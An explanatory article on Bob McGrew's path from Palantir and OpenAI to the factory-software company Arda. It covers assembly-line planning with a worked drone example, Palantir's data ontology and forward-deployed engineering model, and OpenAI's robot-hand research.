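# Bob McGrew's path from Palantir and OpenAI to the factory-software company Arda

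## How a product design becomes an assembly line, and why automating one is slow

Bob McGrew led product work at Palantir, a maker of data software, for about a decade. He joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2017 and was its chief research officer when he left in 2024. In 2025 he co-founded Arda, which launched publicly on 20 October 2026 with about $230 million raised and the weapons maker Anduril as its first customer. Arda sells AI software that turns new product designs into working assembly lines, as Dina reported in *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* (2026). McGrew's move raises the questions of what a career in business software and AI research brings to factory automation, and how much one founder's choice shows about where former leaders of AI labs see opportunity.

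Manufacturing engineers do most of the work of turning a product design into a process for building it.

### From design files to a plan

This engineer receives the design as a parts list and CAD files, which are computer models of the parts and their geometry. Designers tend to group the list by function, such as propulsion, power or electronics. The factory needs a list in assembly order, including the screws, glue and labels that a designer may have left out. *AI Agents in Manufacturing*, by the software company Dassault Systèmes, says that this conversion takes weeks and that engineers redo half of the work every time the design changes. Dassault sells an AI tool for this job, so its estimate probably describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

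The next step is to choose the order of assembly. Geometry determines much of it, since a part that sits underneath another has to go in earlier. One common method is to take the model apart on screen and reverse the sequence. That works less well for things a CAD file describes badly, like floppy cables or glue that needs an hour to set.

The engineer then divides the sequence into tasks, estimates how long each one takes, and picks the tools and fixtures. A fixture holds a part in a known position while someone works on it. The engineer assigns each task to a station, a place on the line where a worker or machine does a fixed set of tasks, and adds quality checks wherever a mistake would be expensive to find later. Finally, the engineer writes the work instructions, the step-by-step documents that assembly workers follow.

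In a job advertisement from Anduril, the manufacturing engineer is responsible for the manufacturing parts list, work instructions, process flows, floor plans, time studies and capacity analysis. Arda's software drafts much of the same material from the design files, and engineers review and refine each step, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arda Raises $232M to Make Factories Reconfigure at Software Speed* (2026).

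Other manufacturers have the same problem, and at least one, the Chinese shipping-container maker CIMC, has tried a similar fix. Its team leaders were spending hours reading blueprints instead of running their crews. According to a University of Hong Kong case study, CIMC brought in an AI agent that reads the parts list and CAD drawings, identifies which parts need bending, milling or drilling, and drafts workstation assignments and labour estimates.

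### A worked example with six tasks

Take a small drone, an invented example. Six tasks turn its parts into a finished product, and they take 23 minutes in all.

| Task | Minutes | Must come after | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bolt motors to frame | 5 | nothing | 1 |
| B. Mount circuit board | 3 | nothing | 2 |
| C. Wire motors to board | 3 | A and B | 2 |
| D. Fit battery on top of board | 4 | C | 3 |
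| E. Close cover | 2 | D | 3 |
| F. Test the drone | 6 | E | 4 |

The factory needs to build 80 drones in a 480-minute shift. The takt time is the working time divided by the units needed, here 6 minutes, and no station may spend longer than that on a drone. Each drone takes 23 minutes of work, and 23 divided by 6 is 3.83, so the line needs at least four stations.

Whether four are enough is a separate question, which researchers call simple assembly line balancing. *DGA$_2$D* (2026), a paper on using language models to design algorithms, gives three rules: every task goes to exactly one station, no station exceeds the time limit, and no task sits at an earlier station than a task it depends on. The aim is to use as few stations as possible. The paper also describes a simple procedure that takes the tasks in an order that respects their dependencies, puts each one in the first permitted station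 with enough time left, and opens a new station when none has room.

For the drone, the motors take five minutes at station 1. The board takes three minutes, too long for the time left there, so it goes to station 2 along with the wiring. The battery and cover fill station 3, and the test fills station 4. The stations have 5, 6, 6 and 6 minutes of work, and every task comes after the ones it depends on.

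This line has almost no slack, and it is the only grouping that works with four stations. The test and the motors each need their own station because no other task fits in the spare minute. That leaves 12 minutes of work for the other two stations, and the only way to split it evenly is 3 + 3 and 4 + 2.

### Moving the battery

Now the designers move the battery into a bay underneath the circuit board, perhaps to improve the drone's balance. No task takes longer, but the battery has to go in before the board covers the bay, so the order becomes battery, board, wiring, cover.

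That makes the old line plan unworkable, because it put the battery and cover at the same station, and the board and wiring now have to come between them. Doing all four tasks at one station would take 12 minutes.

The engineer can add a fifth station, which restores the pace but requires another bench and another worker. Keeping four stations slows the line. The best arrangement then puts the battery and board at one station, which takes seven minutes, and the shift yields 68 drones instead of 80. But if a better tool cuts the combined time for the battery and board to six minutes, four stations are enough to keep the original pace. In practice, the answer also depends on who is on shift. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Assembly Line Worker Assignment* (2013) studies lines where each worker has a different speed at each task, so the engineer has to assign people and tasks together.

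When people staff the line, the remaining work is mostly editing. The engineer updates the parts list and rewrites the work instructions for the battery and board. A new quality check confirms that the board has not pinched the battery lead, and a new rule requires the lead to stay unplugged until the wiring is done. The drone's underside now sits lower, so the cradles that hold it need a deeper recess. Someone wheels in a bench if the plan calls for one, and a supervisor shows the crew the new steps. If the battery sticks on the way in, a worker will tilt it and try again without needing a written instruction.

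Anduril sets up its factories for this kind of change. Cushman's *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale* describes a production line in Ohio for the YFQ-44, an uncrewed combat aircraft, where all the equipment at a station moves easily to suit a new layout or a different product. Matt Grimm, Anduril's chief operating officer, told reporters there that the company avoids large cranes and other fixed infrastructure so that it can double, shrink or move a line.

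### The same change on a robot line

Robots need all of that replanning too. Then the hardware starts.

The gripper, the robot's hand, used to hold the battery by its sides and set it down on an open surface. In a tight bay there may be no room for its fingers. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed nine manufacturers, robot makers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. A maker of power tools and appliances told them that when a line has to handle new objects, companies often redesign the whole work cell around the changed gripper.

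Robots also need more accurate fixtures than people do. A person can cope with a cradle that is a millimetre out, but a robot lowering a board onto four posts often can't, and uncertainty about how the gripper holds the part makes the problem worse. One remedy is for the robot to set the part down in a shaped holder and grip it again. *Soft Regrasping Tool Inspired by Jamming Gripper* (2025) points out that most such holders are rigid and have one fixed shape, which makes them impractical for short-lived and varied products. It proposes replacing them with a membrane full of glass beads that moulds to the part.

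Since the drone now sits differently in its cradle, the positions in the robot's program are wrong too. Someone has to recalibrate by measuring where things are and correcting the program to match. Sometimes correcting the numbers is not enough. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested an automated workflow that writes robot programs, in a simulated cell where the robot stacked 14 boxes into a pyramid. With short boxes and the right-hand pallet, the program worked the first time. The job with taller boxes and the left-hand pallet is nearly identical when described in words, but the arm ran into limits on its reach and joint angles, and the workflow needed further corrections.

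Upfront programming is only a small part of the effort of bringing a robot workstation into production, according to *BANSAI* (2024), a paper on industrial robot programming. Engineers then refine the program at the real workstation until it meets the targets for speed, robustness and quality, which is slow and takes experts. Cameras can add to this work. The appliance maker in the interviews had a vision system that failed after small changes to the parts.

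Safety also slows automation. An arm sold as safe may be holding something dangerous, so certification has to cover the whole set-up, including the tool and the part. Sanneman and colleagues toured an electronics manufacturer that used almost only arms designed to work beside people, but kept all of them behind Plexiglass because the parts had sharp edges. A robot that pushes a battery into a tight bay would presumably need a new safety assessment.

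An outside firm, called a systems integrator, often does this work, designing and installing the automated line. The interviewees said that manufacturers have to call the integrator back even for small changes, and some said there are too few integrators. One large robot maker put the cost of integration at four to five times the cost of the robot. Surprises add to that cost. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project in which the integrator designed a system, then found that the site had changed and a pole now blocked the robot's path. Moving the battery affects nearly everything that *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) lists as easy for planners to miss when robots share work with people: line balancing, part feeding, fixtures, the need for several grippers, and safety.

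Some of the delay is therefore organisational, and a company can reduce it without better robots. The electronics manufacturer decided that relying on integrators was a liability and took the work in-house. It considered the knowledge it gained worth the early mistakes and slow progress. Easier programming alone may help less than hoped. A carmaker in the same study said that the new easy-to-program arms were not yet speeding up integration because they weren't robust enough for its lines.

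The complaint in those interviews has not gone away, although they are more than six years old and AI has changed enormously since. *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) finds that minor product changes still require significant manual adjustment, even on robots with simplified programming interfaces. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, cites several works in which frequent product changes raise the effort and cost of reprogramming. Research on generating robot motion directly from a design has made partial progress. *Leveraging Two Robotic Arms for Tight Assembly Performance Gains* (2026) describes a method that turns CAD models into coordinated movements for two arms, but only for one assembly operation, not yet for a whole product.

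### A day against three to six months

McGrew told CNBC that after a design change, a factory can retrain a person in a day but needs three to six months to change the automation, as quoted in The News' *Ex-OpenAI executive Bob McGrew launches Arda to accelerate US manufacturing*. Both figures are reconfiguration times, or how long a line needs before it can build a changed design correctly.

The direction of that claim is well supported, but its size is harder to check. According to a 2016 report in Business Standard, Mercedes was moving work from robots back to skilled crews at its plant in Sindelfingen, Germany, because the robots could not keep up with the variety of models and options. The crews could shift a production line in a weekend, while reprogramming the robots and shifting assembly used to take weeks. The ratio between those times is perhaps ten to one, while McGrew's figures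 imply about a hundred to one.

The two cases may differ because a big carmaker has robot engineers on hand and can often keep its existing equipment, while a smaller manufacturer may need new fixtures and an outside integrator. Nexithon Technologies also says that automating a single station for the first time takes three to six months. If both figures are right, changing a station takes about as long as building one. That is plausible for the battery, which might need a new gripper, a new fixture and another round of tuning, but much less so for a screw hole that moves two millimetres.

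The one-day figure somewhat understates the wait on a manual line, because it covers training but not the replanning that has to come first. Engineers have to revise the parts list, the assembly order, the stations and the instructions. That work could easily be most of the wait, and Arda has started there, with software for planning manual lines.

Automated lines are poorly suited to products that keep changing. By McGrew's numbers, a drone maker that revises its design every four months would have a robot line that was out of date for at least three of those months. The appliance maker told Sanneman and colleagues that automating makes no sense without a large production run, because lines take so long to set up. The carmaker said final assembly was less automated because it needs the most flexibility, though the company wanted to automate more of it.

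## Palantir, to 2016: building software at the customer's site

McGrew also dealt with rigid tools in his first career, at Palantir. He built software there for intelligence agencies, whose questions changed faster than their databases could.

### From Stanford to Palantir

McGrew studied at Stanford, where he was in the same fraternity as Joe Lonsdale, who later co-founded Palantir. Both interned at PayPal in its early days. Lonsdale recalled in *Ep 66* (2023) that Palantir then hired McGrew as its second engineer. McGrew built its first products for intelligence agencies, and later led engineering and helped run the company.

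The years between PayPal and Palantir are less certain. According to me.sh's *Bob McGrew*, an online profile of doubtful quality, he started a doctorate in computer science and left it for industry. A Robert McGrew, probably the same person, published a game-theory paper with the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham, *Using Contracts to Influence the Outcome of a Game* (2004).

The second-engineer story, which also circulates on social media, is fairly credible. Lonsdale is a friend, but he was there, and his claim is specific. Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's chief technology officer, was employee number 13. In StationLM's *Ep 153* (2026), a transcript of Lonsdale's podcast, Sankar singles out McGrew among the dozen people already there. Sankar joined in 2006, according to the World Economic Forum's *Shyam Sankar*, and McGrew's name is on a patent application that Palantir filed that November.

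So McGrew started in 2006 at the latest, and no earlier than 2003 or 2004, when Palantir was founded. Lonsdale says he began working part-time for OpenAI in 2016 and moved there full-time in 2017. Lonsdale also says he led engineering at Palantir, while The News calls him the product lead for over a decade. He may well have done both. Either way, he seems to have worked mainly on the product that all customers shared, rather than at any one customer's site.

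### Joining the records

Palantir grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the CIA was an early investor and a major customer, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The company set out to sell analysis software, assuming its customers had already integrated their data. Customers all claimed they had, but Palantir found "a complete mess", Sankar recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*. The usual remedy was a five-year consulting project that never really ended.

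Part of the difficulty was that an ordinary database has a fixed structure of tables, chosen when it is built. If analysts become interested in vehicles, a database administrator has to add tables or alter the old ones, which disrupts everything else. *Creating data in a data store using a dynamic ontology* (Jain, McGrew and Gettings, 2011), the patent that came out of the 2006 application, gives intelligence analysis as an example of work that suits such systems badly. Factories have much the same trouble when they have to call the integrator back for every small change to a robot line.

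Their answer was an ontology, a shared model laid over the customer's separate databases. It represents the customer's real objects, such as people and meetings, and the links between them, such as a friendship between two people. Each object has properties, such as a phone number. The customer can change the model at any time. To add vehicles, for example, a user opens an editor, creates a type called Vehicle and chooses its properties.

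Suppose, to invent a case, that a border agency and a police force each hold a record of the same woman.

| | Border database | Police database | Joined object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Smith, Jane | Jane Smith | First: Jane; last: Smith |
| Passport | 4471 | 4471 | 4471 |
| Arrived | 3 March | no entry | 3 March (source: border) |
| Phone | no entry | 555-0142 | 555-0142 (source: police) |

The two databases write her name differently, so a user defines a parser for each format, which is a rule that recognises a pattern and puts each part in the right place. One parser treats whatever comes before a comma as the last name, and the other handles names written with the first name first. The software tries the parsers in turn until one fits. If none does, it reports an error or drops the value. A further check can catch invalid values, such as a US state code that isn't on the list of two-letter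 abbreviations.

That puts both records in the same form, but someone still has to decide whether they describe the same person. Here the passport number shows that they do. With two Jane Smiths and no passport numbers, whoever decided would have to use their judgement, and a mistake would link one woman's phone to another woman's journey.

The joined object records where each value came from, so an agency can share some of its data and keep the rest secret. Palantir's *Back-End Application Overview*, a 2013 manual, describes a version in which administrators set permissions for each data source. An analyst with access only to the police data sees Jane Smith's phone number but not her arrival date. A separate permission level, called discovery, lets users learn that data exists without reading it, so they know there is something to ask for.

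Each customer can have its own model on top of the same software. In the manual's examples, a police unit's model includes suspects, arrests and defence attorneys, while a military unit's includes combatants, battles and enemy camps.

### Engineers in the building

The ontology gave Palantir a place to put the data, but the company still had to learn what analysts wanted to do with it. Because the analysts' work was secret, Palantir could not learn this through ordinary interviews, according to *Lessons from Bob McGrew*, a digest of his talks. Instead, the team built a demonstration, showed it to the customer, and used the reaction to build another. It found that every agency needed something slightly different, so Palantir made the software adaptable and sent engineers to adapt it.

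These were forward deployed engineers (FDEs), who work at the customer's site, build what the product lacks and report back on what it should include. McGrew explained the method in September 2025 on a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, *The FDE Playbook for AI Startups with Bob McGrew*. He said Palantir at first treated the site work as an unavoidable service that it didn't much want. He credits Sankar with recognising it as a way to discover what the product should be.

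Y Combinator calls McGrew a pioneer of the model, which is reasonable if "pioneer" doesn't mean sole inventor. Lonsdale says that Sankar, who joined the Army Reserve alongside McGrew in 2025, coined the name. Sankar credits the idea to the chief executive, Alex Karp, who thought Palantir would fail if only salespeople dealt with customers. Sankar remembers working 18 hours a day for two weeks on the first real deployment, just to get the software running. The problem was often in the customer's underlying systems, which Palantir's engineers also had to fix.

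McGrew described two kinds of team at each site. Echo teams consist of people from the customer's field, who manage the customer relationship and choose which problems to work on. He wants rebels for this job, experts who think their field's methods are broken, presumably because experts who are content with the old process would probably ask for software that reproduces it. Delta teams are the software engineers who build the solution. For these he wants fast prototypers who don't mind throwing code away, rather than perfectionists.

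The Delta team builds what McGrew calls a gravel road, the simplest route to one customer's goal. The product team at headquarters then has to turn it into a paved road that many customers can use.

Paving is the difficult part. An agency might want a screen for tracking couriers who carry cash between two particular cities. A Delta team could build this quickly, but no other customer would want it. The paved version might track any object between any two places, so that a police force could use it for stolen cars. But if the product team makes the tool too general, the engineers at the next site have to build nearly everything again. Peregian Digital Hub's *The FDE Model* (2026) summarises McGrew's own example from the talk: if the team fits the ontology too closely to one customer, the product is worthless at the next site.

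The arrangement also causes fights. Sankar says field engineers get satisfaction from solving the problem, even with a makeshift fix, while product engineers get it from building the thing properly, whether or not anyone needs it. He says each group believes it does 80% of the work. He calls the balance unstable and thinks it takes a "dictator" between the two groups to keep the tension productive. As head of engineering, McGrew presumably spent a lot of time in these arguments.

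Demonstrations remained useful after the early guesswork. Each time Palantir showed the product to a new customer, the features had to work together on a problem the customer recognised, and awkward features stood out. The team asked how any proposed feature would help an analyst stop a terrorist plot.

Business software companies usually charge per user or by usage. McGrew recommends charging for solving the customer's problem, and sometimes agreeing to wait for payment until the project works. The seller carries most of the early risk, so choosing the right problem matters. McGrew advises picking one of the top priorities of the customer's leaders, because otherwise nobody at the customer has the energy or authority to push the change through. If the project succeeds, the next problem is more valuable and the contract gets bigger.

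He thinks a company whose product sells well without engineers on site should carry on without them. He recommends the approach to AI start-ups because agents have no incumbent product, so somebody has to go and find out what the product should be. According to Peregian Digital Hub's summary, more than twenty Y Combinator start-ups were hiring for the role, up from almost none three years earlier.

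### Is it just consulting?

For years people dismissed Palantir as a consulting company "masquerading as software", according to *Reflections on Palantir*, written by a former forward deployed engineer there who still owns the stock. The complaint is about economics. A software company can sell the same program many times at little extra cost, while a consultancy needs roughly twice as many consultants to double its revenue. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) argues from the point of view of working data analysts that custom consulting is worth less than boxed software because it doesn't scale.

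McGrew accepts that the model can turn into consulting. He argues that the product should do a growing share of the work, so that each dollar of results costs less to deliver and margins improve even as contracts get bigger. One sign of progress is that the engineers on site choose to use the company's product instead of writing something from scratch.

Palantir's public accounts offer a way to test that claim. Simply Statistics calculated from the filing for Palantir's stock-market listing that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service, was about 72% in 2018 and 67% in 2019. Those margins are closer to a software company's than a consultancy's, but they fell between the two years.

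However, the sceptics had a good case on the 2019 figures, because gross margin leaves out many expenses. Palantir lost about $580 million that year on revenue of $742 million, according to Fortune's *A peek into Palantir's financials* (2020). It spent 61% of revenue on sales and marketing, according to FinTech Futures' *Palantir lost $579m in 2019 according to leaked S-1 filing*. When a company wins customers by sending engineers to build things for them, some of its selling cost is probably engineering. After sales and marketing, the 67% gross margin left about six cents of each dollar of revenue for research, administration and everything else.

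Palantir's operating expenses, which don't include the direct cost of delivery, fell from 157% of revenue in the first half of 2019 to 107% in the first half of 2020. The company was still making a heavy loss. For the third quarter of 2020, Palantir (2020) reported a contribution margin of 56%, meaning the share of revenue left after the costs of delivery, sales and marketing. That figure is not directly comparable with the six cents, because it leaves out what Palantir paid employees in stock.

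Palantir's latest profit margins are well above those of consultancies. In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir (2026) reported a net profit of 49% of revenue, compared with a net loss of 78% in 2019. Its operating margin was 47% after deducting stock pay. Revenue for the quarter was $2.3 billion, about three times the figure for all of 2019.

The contracts also grew, as they must if McGrew's argument is right. In the third quarter of 2025, existing customers spent about a third more than they had a year earlier, according to Palantir (2025). A year later, the company signed 64 deals worth at least $10 million each in a single quarter.

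Cheaper delivery can't explain most of the improvement, because gross margin, excluding stock pay, rose only from 81% in late 2020 to 84% in late 2025. Spending on sales, development and administration changed more, growing far more slowly than revenue. That fits McGrew's account if a better product meant less custom building to win each customer. It also fits a simpler explanation, that demand for AI surged and Palantir had a product to sell. Revenue grew 25% in 2019 and 96% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Palantir used forward deployed engineers in both periods, so their use alone doesn't explain the faster growth.

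Foundry, Palantir's general platform for business customers to join data and build applications, did not reach the market until 2017, the year McGrew moved to OpenAI full-time. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether Palantir's earlier commercial work had been a set of custom deployments, Sankar agreed and described it as a period of experiment. He also called 2017 arguably the company's worst year financially.

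On the commercial side, at least, Palantir spent most of McGrew's time there building rough software for individual customers. Some of that work later became applications inside Foundry, but the results that best support his argument came after he had left. The company was still losing money some 16 years after its founding, so a start-up that copies the method needs investors who can wait.

### What carries over to a factory

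The method also works for customers outside intelligence agencies. Commercial customers brought in 53% of Palantir's revenue in 2019, according to Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public*, and some of them were manufacturers. Ted Mabrey, Palantir's head of global commercial business, told Stratechery that the company helped Airbus speed up production of its A350 airliner by 33%. This is Palantir's account of its own work, and Airbus presumably made other changes that sped up production, but it does show that a large manufacturer found a use for the software.

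The ontology suits a factory well. The drone battery that the designers moved, for example, might have one number in the CAD file, another in the purchasing system, and a nickname in the work instructions. If these are joined into one object and linked to its station, fixture and quality checks, an engineer can see what the move affects before it causes problems on the line. According to Lenny's Newsletter, 95% of companies' data problems are about getting access to data, cleaning it and joining it, and the rest are about analysis. The exact figure is doubtful, but it agrees with what Palantir found at its first customers.

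Palantir's 2013 software also gave each investigation its own view of the data, so analysts could test a theory without disturbing their colleagues. An engineer choosing between a four-station and a five-station production line similarly wants to test each option without disturbing others' work.

An ontology can only join data that somebody has recorded, though. Designers leave screws and glue off the parts list, and a worker who tilts a sticking battery and tries again has never written that down. This is the best argument for putting engineers on the factory floor, since two plants with the same machines may still do the job differently. A good Echo recruit would be a manufacturing engineer who is tired of retyping parts lists. The Delta engineer would write software to import the plant's old, unusual file format.

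They would have an easier time than Palantir's engineers did at intelligence agencies, because they could stand next to the production line, watch, and ask the crew what goes wrong. Demonstrations are still a good way to test whether software is useful, but they are less needed as a substitute for asking questions.

Charging for outcomes should also be easier, because a factory can count drones per shift, defects, and days between a design change and the first correct unit, whereas nobody can count the plots that would otherwise have happened. But the software company and its customer would still have to agree on who is responsible for a missed target, and whether the company gets paid if the line falls short because the motors arrived late. A seller that waits for results could also spend months paying engineers while a toolmaker finishes the fixtures.

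Factories and intelligence agencies have different secrecy concerns. An ordinary plant has little use for Palantir's elaborate access rules, although a weapons maker like Anduril has plenty. The more general problem is secrecy between customers. Building a product this way means taking what engineers learned at one plant and putting it into software that other plants buy. A manufacturer may refuse if it considers its process its main advantage over competitors. Intelligence agencies guard their secrets more fiercely, but they don't compete with each other on price.

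Dassault and others already sell software to manufacturing engineers, so Arda has to fit in with those tools or replace them. McGrew's reason for using the method with AI agents is that no established product exists, which is only half true in Arda's market.

Cost may also rule out many plants. Palantir grew by serving customers with very large budgets, which most manufacturers don't have. AI may help. Lenny's Newsletter reports that new tools let less technical staff do custom work that used to take senior engineers, which makes Palantir's approach viable for contracts of $250,000 where it once needed $5 million. If that is right, a mid-sized factory could afford it, though having Anduril as a first customer won't show whether that is true.

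The biggest difference is hardware. Palantir can copy its code for the next customer at almost no cost, but integration makes up most of the price of a robot line, and nearly all of that work has to be redone at each site. The consulting objection is therefore much stronger against a company that installs robot lines than against one that sells planning software. McGrew's co-founders at Arda also came from Palantir, and the company has started with planning software.

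## 2016 to 2021: a checkers-playing robot, then robot hands at OpenAI

After Palantir, McGrew wanted to start his own robotics company. By 2016 he had a robot that used camera images to play checkers and moved the pieces itself. He called the project fun but "really far away from any form of commercialization" in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview. Checkers pieces are flat and identical and sit on a marked grid, which makes them much easier for a robot to handle than most factory parts.

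He joined OpenAI instead. OpenAI's *Team update*, which introduced new staff when the company had 45 people, lists robotics as his focus. According to the update, he had led engineering and product management at Palantir, and before that he was a doctoral candidate at Stanford's AI lab.

OpenAI had no plans to sell robots either. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the aim was to demonstrate the power of machine learning. The team relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score called the reward. The training produces a policy, a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs movements. Peter Welinder, who joined at about the same time and became robotics lead, said in *Peter Welinder*, an interview by the AI development tools company Weights & Biases, that the team wanted to build general-purpose robots but had no clear idea how.

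### Learning from a miss

McGrew and nine co-authors wrote *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the first of three papers that trace this work. It addressed a basic problem with the simplest kind of reward, which indicates only whether the robot has succeeded. A robot that starts out moving at random almost never succeeds, so it has little to learn from.

The usual remedy is to reward partial progress, such as moving a box closer to its target. Designing such a reward takes expertise, and the simple versions the researchers tried all failed. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it the wrong way lowered the reward.

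They illustrated the problem with a row of switches that a program flips one at a time until they match a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so random flipping will almost never find the right one. A standard algorithm could solve the puzzle with up to 13 switches, but with hindsight replay added, it solved puzzles with 50.

The method treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at something else. Suppose a robot arm hits a puck towards a target 80 cm away, and the puck stops after 50 cm. The reward is −1 at every step that leaves the puck more than 20 cm from the target, and 0 otherwise. (The distances travelled are invented.)

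| Step | Puck's position afterwards | Reward for the real target, 80 cm | Reward for a substitute target, 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm swings | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| Arm hits puck | 20 cm | −1 | −1 |
| Puck slides to a stop | 50 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the real target, every step gets the same score, and the program learns almost nothing. So it stores the attempt again with the target changed to 50 cm, as an example of a successful 50 cm shot. This is valid because the target affects the arm's actions but not how the puck slides. The policy takes the target as an input, so after many misses at different distances it learns how hard to hit the puck for any distance, including 80 cm.

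The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper. It had to push a box across a table, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm learned none of these tasks, but with hindsight replay it learned all of them almost perfectly. The researchers made the lifting task easier by starting half the practice runs with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this wasn't necessary.

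They then tested the lifting policy on a real arm, and it succeeded in two trials out of five. In simulation it had been given the box's exact position, while the real camera's estimates were slightly off. They retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in the positions, and it succeeded in all five trials. Five trials are very few, but deliberately making the simulation unreliable became the team's main method.

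### A block in a robot's palm

The team had started with a very expensive mobile robot, which it screwed to the floor and used as an arm. Welinder said that even picking up blocks was hard. So the team went to a robotics conference and asked what would impress people. The answers were robots with many joints and tasks with a lot of contact between robot and object, and manipulating an object with a robot hand involves both.

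*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which McGrew also co-authored, used a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The hand had to turn a block in its palm to match a target orientation, then repeat this with new targets until it dropped the block or got stuck.

The real hand couldn't be used for training because reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts. But the simulation was only a rough copy of the hand. For example, it treated the fingers and block as perfectly rigid and turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons. A policy trained in a single simulation like this tends to learn its inaccuracies and fail on the real robot.

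The researchers used domain randomization, which means training the robot in many simulations whose physics and appearance vary at random. A policy that can cope with all these variations can probably cope with the real world too. Each practice run randomly changed the block's size by up to 5%, the weights by up to 50% and the friction by up to 30%. It also added delays, small random shoves and sensor noise. To train the separate network that located the block from camera images, the researchers varied the lighting, surfaces and camera positions.

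Memory also helped the policy, which was never given the block's size or weight but could keep track of how the block had responded so far in each run. From the policy's internal state after five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

Randomizing the simulation increased the simulated experience the policy needed to reach the same performance from about three years to about 100. The researchers ran simulations on 384 machines at once, so training took about 50 hours of real time instead of an hour and a half.

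On the real hand, the policy managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with 50 in simulation, the most a trial allowed. The ten real trials ranged from one turn to 50. A policy trained without randomization managed a median of zero, so the technique clearly mattered, even with so few trials.

The policy had trouble with other shapes. After further training on an eight-sided prism, it managed a median of five turns. With a ball, it never managed more than a few. Failures also came from details the researchers had left out of the simulation, such as a screw hole in the hand that caught the edge of the block.

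### The cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the team used the same model of hand to manipulate a much harder object. The paper lists McGrew among six people who led aspects of the project and set research directions. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team.

The title is slightly misleading, because a conventional program called the Kociemba solver chose the moves and the learned policy only carried them out. The policy needed only to rotate the top face by a quarter turn and to flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The researchers said openly that the problem they were working on was sensing and control.

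Their main technical advance was automatic domain randomization. In 2018 they had chosen the range of each simulation parameter, such as friction or cube size, by hand, which took months of tuning. Now an algorithm set each parameter's lower and upper limits during training, and the simulation drew values uniformly at random between them. Both limits started at the same value, based on measurements of the real hand, so nothing varied at first.

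The algorithm then repeated these steps:

1. Pick one parameter and set it to one edge of its range, while drawing the others at random.
2. Run the policy and count its successes.
3. After enough runs at that edge, take the average. If it is above an upper threshold, move the edge outwards to widen the range. If it is below a lower threshold, move the edge inwards.

If gravity ranges from 9 to 10.6 metres per second squared, for example, and the policy does well at 10.6, the upper limit might rise to 10.7, making training slightly harder. By the end of the actual training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14, compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the cube's width from 49 to 66 mm. Starting with wide ranges was much slower, presumably because an untrained policy fails at nearly everything and gets little useful feedback.

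The researchers compared the methods on the earlier task of turning a block. They measured how varied the training was by taking the logarithm of the width of each parameter's range and averaging the results, so a higher number means more variety.

| Training | Variety | Median turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 14 days | −0.35 at most | 1 |
| Automatic, after 15 hours | −0.88 | 0.5 |
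| Automatic, after 4 days | −0.14 | 2 |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 0.13 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longest run | 0.39 | 42 |

The two 14-day runs used the same computing power, so they are the fairest comparison. The comparison still slightly disadvantages the older method because nobody had retuned its ranges after the team modified the hand and the simulation, though the automatic method is designed to save that work. The longest run also used more computing power, so variety may not explain all of its lead.

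When the researchers also retested the original 2018 policy on the updated equipment, its median fell from 13 turns to two. They attributed the drop to changes in the hand's setup and the simulation. That result would worry a factory manager, because production equipment also wears out and is repaired and replaced.

Randomization mattered just as much for vision. A network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones. With randomization, the errors were about 7 degrees in simulated images and 8 degrees in real ones.

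The cube policy trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, accumulating roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. It could also adapt while it worked. In simulation, later flips took about four seconds each, 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. On the real hand, they tied fingers together, fitted a rubber glove and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves each time, although the researchers did not measure how much worse it did.

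For the main test, they gave the robot a solved cube and had it carry out a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube and easier to set up. The scramble had 17 flips and 26 face rotations, the most quarter turns that any position needs to be solved. They ran the best policy ten times with each method of sensing how far the faces had turned.

| Sensing of the faces | Completed half the scramble (22 moves) | Completed all of it (43 moves) |
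|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras | 20% | 0% |

Even in the camera version, the researchers cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the network could detect which way a face had turned, and they used a motion-capture system to track the robot's fingertips.

### Weeks in simulation, years on the hardware

Welinder expected solving the cube in simulation to take about half a year. The team did it in two or three weeks and thought that solving it with the real hand might take another month, but that took about two years.

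Much of that time went to repairs. A policy in training will push every motor to full speed in different directions, and within an hour a finger could be hanging loose. The manufacturer's staff usually ran the hand for five minutes at a time and were horrified to see OpenAI run it all day. Repairs took about a month. The team worked with the manufacturer on sturdier parts, and Akkaya and colleagues report that the finger tendons then lasted five to ten times as long.

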